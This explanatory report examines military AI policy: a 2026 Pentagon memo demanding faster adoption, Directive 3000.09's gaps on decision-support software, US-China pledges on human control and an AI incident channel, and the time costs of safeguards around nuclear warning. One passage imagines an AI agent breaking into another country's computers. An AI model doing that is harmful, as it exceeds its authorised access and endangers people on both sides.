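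## Official rules and safeguards: what governments have ordered and promised

Testing each new model before officers rely on it takes time, and the US government has ordered its forces to move faster. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first". The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, must put the latest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should remove when they delay new systems. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

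In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to do what its users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and he may have meant only that different offices do not have to agree before acting.

### Orders to go faster

Most of the memorandum concerns how quickly the department adopts software, but one project, Agent Network, also concerns how quickly a commander decides to fire. It is meant to develop AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The unclassified text sets no minimum time for a person to check what the agents recommend.

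Hegseth also tied future funding mainly to how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions. An exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI and autonomy faces a budget review. Funding software that people find useful is reasonable, but usage counts do not measure whether people check its recommendations.

In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

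There is less public evidence about China and Russia. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and President Trump said in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins". These statements show that all three governments see a race, but not how long a Chinese or Russian officer spends checking a recommendation.

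### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every attack.

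Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive misses decision-support systems. It covers weapons that select or attack targets with some autonomy, but not software that recommends targets to a person or ranks courses of action. Suppose the same image-recognition program runs in an autonomous drone and on a staff officer's screen. The directive covers only the drone, even though the program has nearly as much influence over who dies if the officer approves each target after five seconds.

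Even when a military uses decision-support systems, the laws of war require whoever plans or approves an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. But those laws do not specify how many minutes or sources that takes.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement that relies on these systems, human review of every machine-generated target at each stage, and readable records of the model's reasoning. They also want lawyers to assess the software as they would a weapon. These proposals would make it easier to find out afterwards who decided what, but the researchers offer no trial showing that officers would catch more errors.

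Hegseth can also rewrite the directive without Congress, because it is departmental policy. His January memorandum set up a board that can waive requirements not based on statute, but the memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, so it is unclear whether the board could waive parts of it. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment, and to protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads. Congress has not passed either.

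Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a text. In December 2024 Russia was one of three states to vote against a General Assembly resolution that called for further consultations. The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, so even a strong new treaty might leave the same gap as the American directive.

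### What the nuclear states have promised

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the US president, affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a broader agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. If the promise covers only the final decision, a program could still filter the warning data, estimate the chance of an attack and write the options, as long as a person gave the order.

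The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" should cover the work of the officer who judges whether a warning is real. Most of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement about human control, but none of these pledges provides for inspections.

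After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a wider understanding. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also said that people should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. These promises differ because the first covers only "major" operations, and Bessent did not explain which operations count as major. A clash between two drone swarms might not count and might still start a war.

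Neither promise would rule out human approval in name only. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi called more generally for AI to always remain under human control.

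### The incident channel

The two governments have also agreed to warn each other about AI accidents. The idea is several years old. American officials hoped to discuss runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, but attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated this as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls. Interest revived in spring 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

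In late September, Washington and Beijing announced, in nearly identical words, an AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was not clear from public statements who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. There has been no public sign since then that the channel has opened.

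The channel may be of little use in a military crisis, even once it opens, because its planners seem to have accidents with AI models in mind. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers. Each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Early warning could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but nobody has yet agreed on the procedure.

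### How far AI has entered nuclear command

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which they say is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes several projects that could bring AI into missile warning. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts, government documents and officers' statements that nuclear uses of AI are further advanced than official assurances suggest.

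| Use in the United States | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated detection and tracking of launches, with people judging the threat | In service | Agahi |
| AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks | Some work under way | Scharre and Depp |
| Machine learning that removes false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude | In development in 2024 | Agahi |
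| Software that links satellite, radar and other intelligence | Planned in September 2026 | Agahi |
| Predicting launches and finding missiles to disable before they fly | Inferred | The New Republic |

The first row is weaker evidence of AI than it may seem, because semi-automated tracking does not require machine learning. No public evidence indicates that any government has let an AI program order a nuclear launch. Much less is known about China and Russia than about the United States.

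The New Republic's inference concerns a different kind of decision, whether to act "left of launch", which is military shorthand for stopping a missile before it takes off, by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing. An early-warning officer can wait for radar to confirm a launch that a satellite has seen. A leader who acts on a forecast has to rely on the program's assessment of an enemy's intentions, because there is no launch yet for radar to confirm.

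The magazine's main example is Rhombus Power, an American company with a $200 million Air Force contract for a decision-making platform. Its software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 25,000 of them (78%) were accurate. To decide whether to believe a predicted nuclear launch, a leader would need to know how many of the software's predicted attacks took place, which the article does not report. The overall accuracy rate is not enough, because a program that predicted "no launch" every day would almost always be right.

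Rhombus also says it helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation, though it might have looked like it. The company has an interest in telling that story, but faster analysis could plausibly have made a government more willing to wait.

### What each safeguard would do to the clock

**Second sources.** A rule against acting on a single sensor has the best historical support. American officers rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking the warning screens against direct sensor data. Such a rule could help a lot even in a crisis. In the earlier illustration, one alarm during a crisis implied a 91% chance of a real attack. If an independent second sensor of the same quality then detected nothing, the chance would fall to 9%.

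The harm from waiting depends on what officials do in the meantime. Suppose a missile flies for 30 minutes and an order takes 8 minutes to carry out, so the leader must decide by minute 22. The radar report arrives at minute 10, and officers assess it by minute 13.

- If a four-minute consultation starts only then, the leader has 5 minutes left.
- If the consultation takes place during the wait, the leader has 9.
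- In the earlier example, which did not require a radar check, the leader had 10.

The rule therefore takes up between one and five minutes. For a missile that arrives in 20 minutes, the deadline would fall at minute 12, just before the assessed radar report. The government would have to break the rule or let the missile hit before responding.

The planned software that links satellites and radars could weaken this safeguard if officers saw only its combined result. Keeping the separate displays would add little delay and preserve the check that worked in 1979.

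**Rejected options.** Talbert proposes that software show commanders the options it left out. This is meant to counter the triage trap, in which a machine narrows the choices before a commander sees them. If each rejected option takes 20 seconds to read, three take a minute. That hardly matters when planning a day of air strikes, but it is a tenth of the ten minutes a president has to decide. Nobody has published a trial of the idea with officers. Israeli personnel were more willing to approve a machine's strikes when its output was explained, so designers would need to test whether a longer display helps people catch errors or only reassures them.

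**Limits on proposals.** Limiting the number of proposals per reviewer protects the time for each decision by reducing how many each person makes. If people reviewed every target at every stage, as has been proposed, and there were four stages with 12 minutes per review, 1,000 targets would need 800 hours of work. Meeting the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour under that rule would take 800 people working without a break, compared with about 20 in the targeting cell that made Maven famous. The Army would have to give up most of the speed, most of the staff savings or most of the checking.

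The arithmetic supports a limit on reviewers' workload, but no army has published figures on how their error rates change with it. A limit also would not help a president facing a single missile warning.

**Deliberate delays.** A compulsory pause takes up some of the time available for a decision, and it helps only if someone uses it to examine evidence. An army can pause only its own side, which may give the enemy an advantage, whereas a stock exchange can halt every trader at once. Pauses are more practical for a strike on a fixed building, where waiting an hour may do no harm, than for a fight between drones. A pause before nuclear retaliation makes sense only if the forces and their commanders can survive that long.

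Soldiers train before a crisis, so training takes no time away from decisions during one and may make those decisions faster. The West Point results are consistent with training helping but do not prove that it does, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their software more than they should have in that war. Exercises that hide known errors among the machine's recommendations would show whether officers catch them.

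**Hotlines.** A call to the rival uses up minutes, but the rival can reveal what sensors cannot, such as that a launch was an accident. The rival may also lie or not answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, points to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model, but warns that the United States and China have no shared idea of when to send a notice or how to respond to one. Without that shared understanding, an unexpected message about a technical fault could itself cause alarm. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis occurs.

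Submarines and mobile missiles that can survive a first strike could give a leader hours or days to decide, while the other safeguards save or use up only minutes. This claim rests mainly on strategic theory, because no nuclear state has ever had to absorb a nuclear attack and then decide how to respond. A government's leaders and communications must also survive, or the submarines may never receive an order.

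Unlike most of the safeguards above, this one depends on a country's rivals as well as its own procedures, and AI could erode it too. The New Republic reports that John Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that wide use of AI to find and constantly watch other states' nuclear forces would be especially destabilising.

### Why missile defence is different

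Some of these safeguards would get people killed if armed forces applied them to missile defence. Suppose a ship's radar first detects an incoming missile 20 kilometres away, and the missile covers a kilometre a second, so it will hit in 20 seconds. If an interceptor needs 8 seconds to reach the missile at a safe distance, the crew have 12 seconds to notice it, identify it and decide whether to fire. An officer who needs 15 seconds to check the screen would launch the interceptor too late to save the ship.

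This is why systems such as Patriot and Aegis have had automatic modes since the 1980s. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, commanders do not need special approval from senior officials for certain systems of this kind that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and the targets are objects, not people.

That exception does not justify automatic retaliation, because the losses are so different. The threshold rule's answer depends only on the ratio between F, the harm from acting on a false alarm, and W, the harm from waiting during a real attack. The numbers below are again invented.

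| Decision | F | W | Fire if the chance of a real attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor over empty sea | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Interceptor where friendly aircraft are flying | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Nuclear retaliation by a country whose forces would survive | 100 | 1 | 99% |

An interceptor is useful only for seconds, because it has to hit the missile before the missile lands. Retaliation cannot stop warheads already in flight, and it is still possible the next day if the retaliatory forces survive. A defensive system also fires at an object it can track as it approaches, and the engagement can end there. A retaliatory strike hits another country, which will probably respond.

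Defensive systems can also be dangerous. As the second row suggests, an automatic mode that suits an empty sea can be unsafe in crowded airspace, and one of the Patriot's mistakes in 2003 happened in that mode. Shooting down a rival's aircraft by mistake could also start the escalation that the defenders wanted to avoid.

The harder cases fall between the two. A government might fire its land-based missiles on warning, before the enemy can destroy them in their silos, and call this protecting its forces, but it would still be launching a nuclear attack in response to an alarm. Left-of-launch operations, which attack missiles before they are fired, are even harder to classify. The New Republic cites the physicist Laura Grego, who criticised an American missile-defence review of 2019 for treating them as part of defence. Such an attack might save a city if the enemy were about to fire, but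 it hits another country's territory on the basis of a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the attacker has started the war. The case for automatic interceptors depends on there being an incoming missile, so it does not extend to these attacks.
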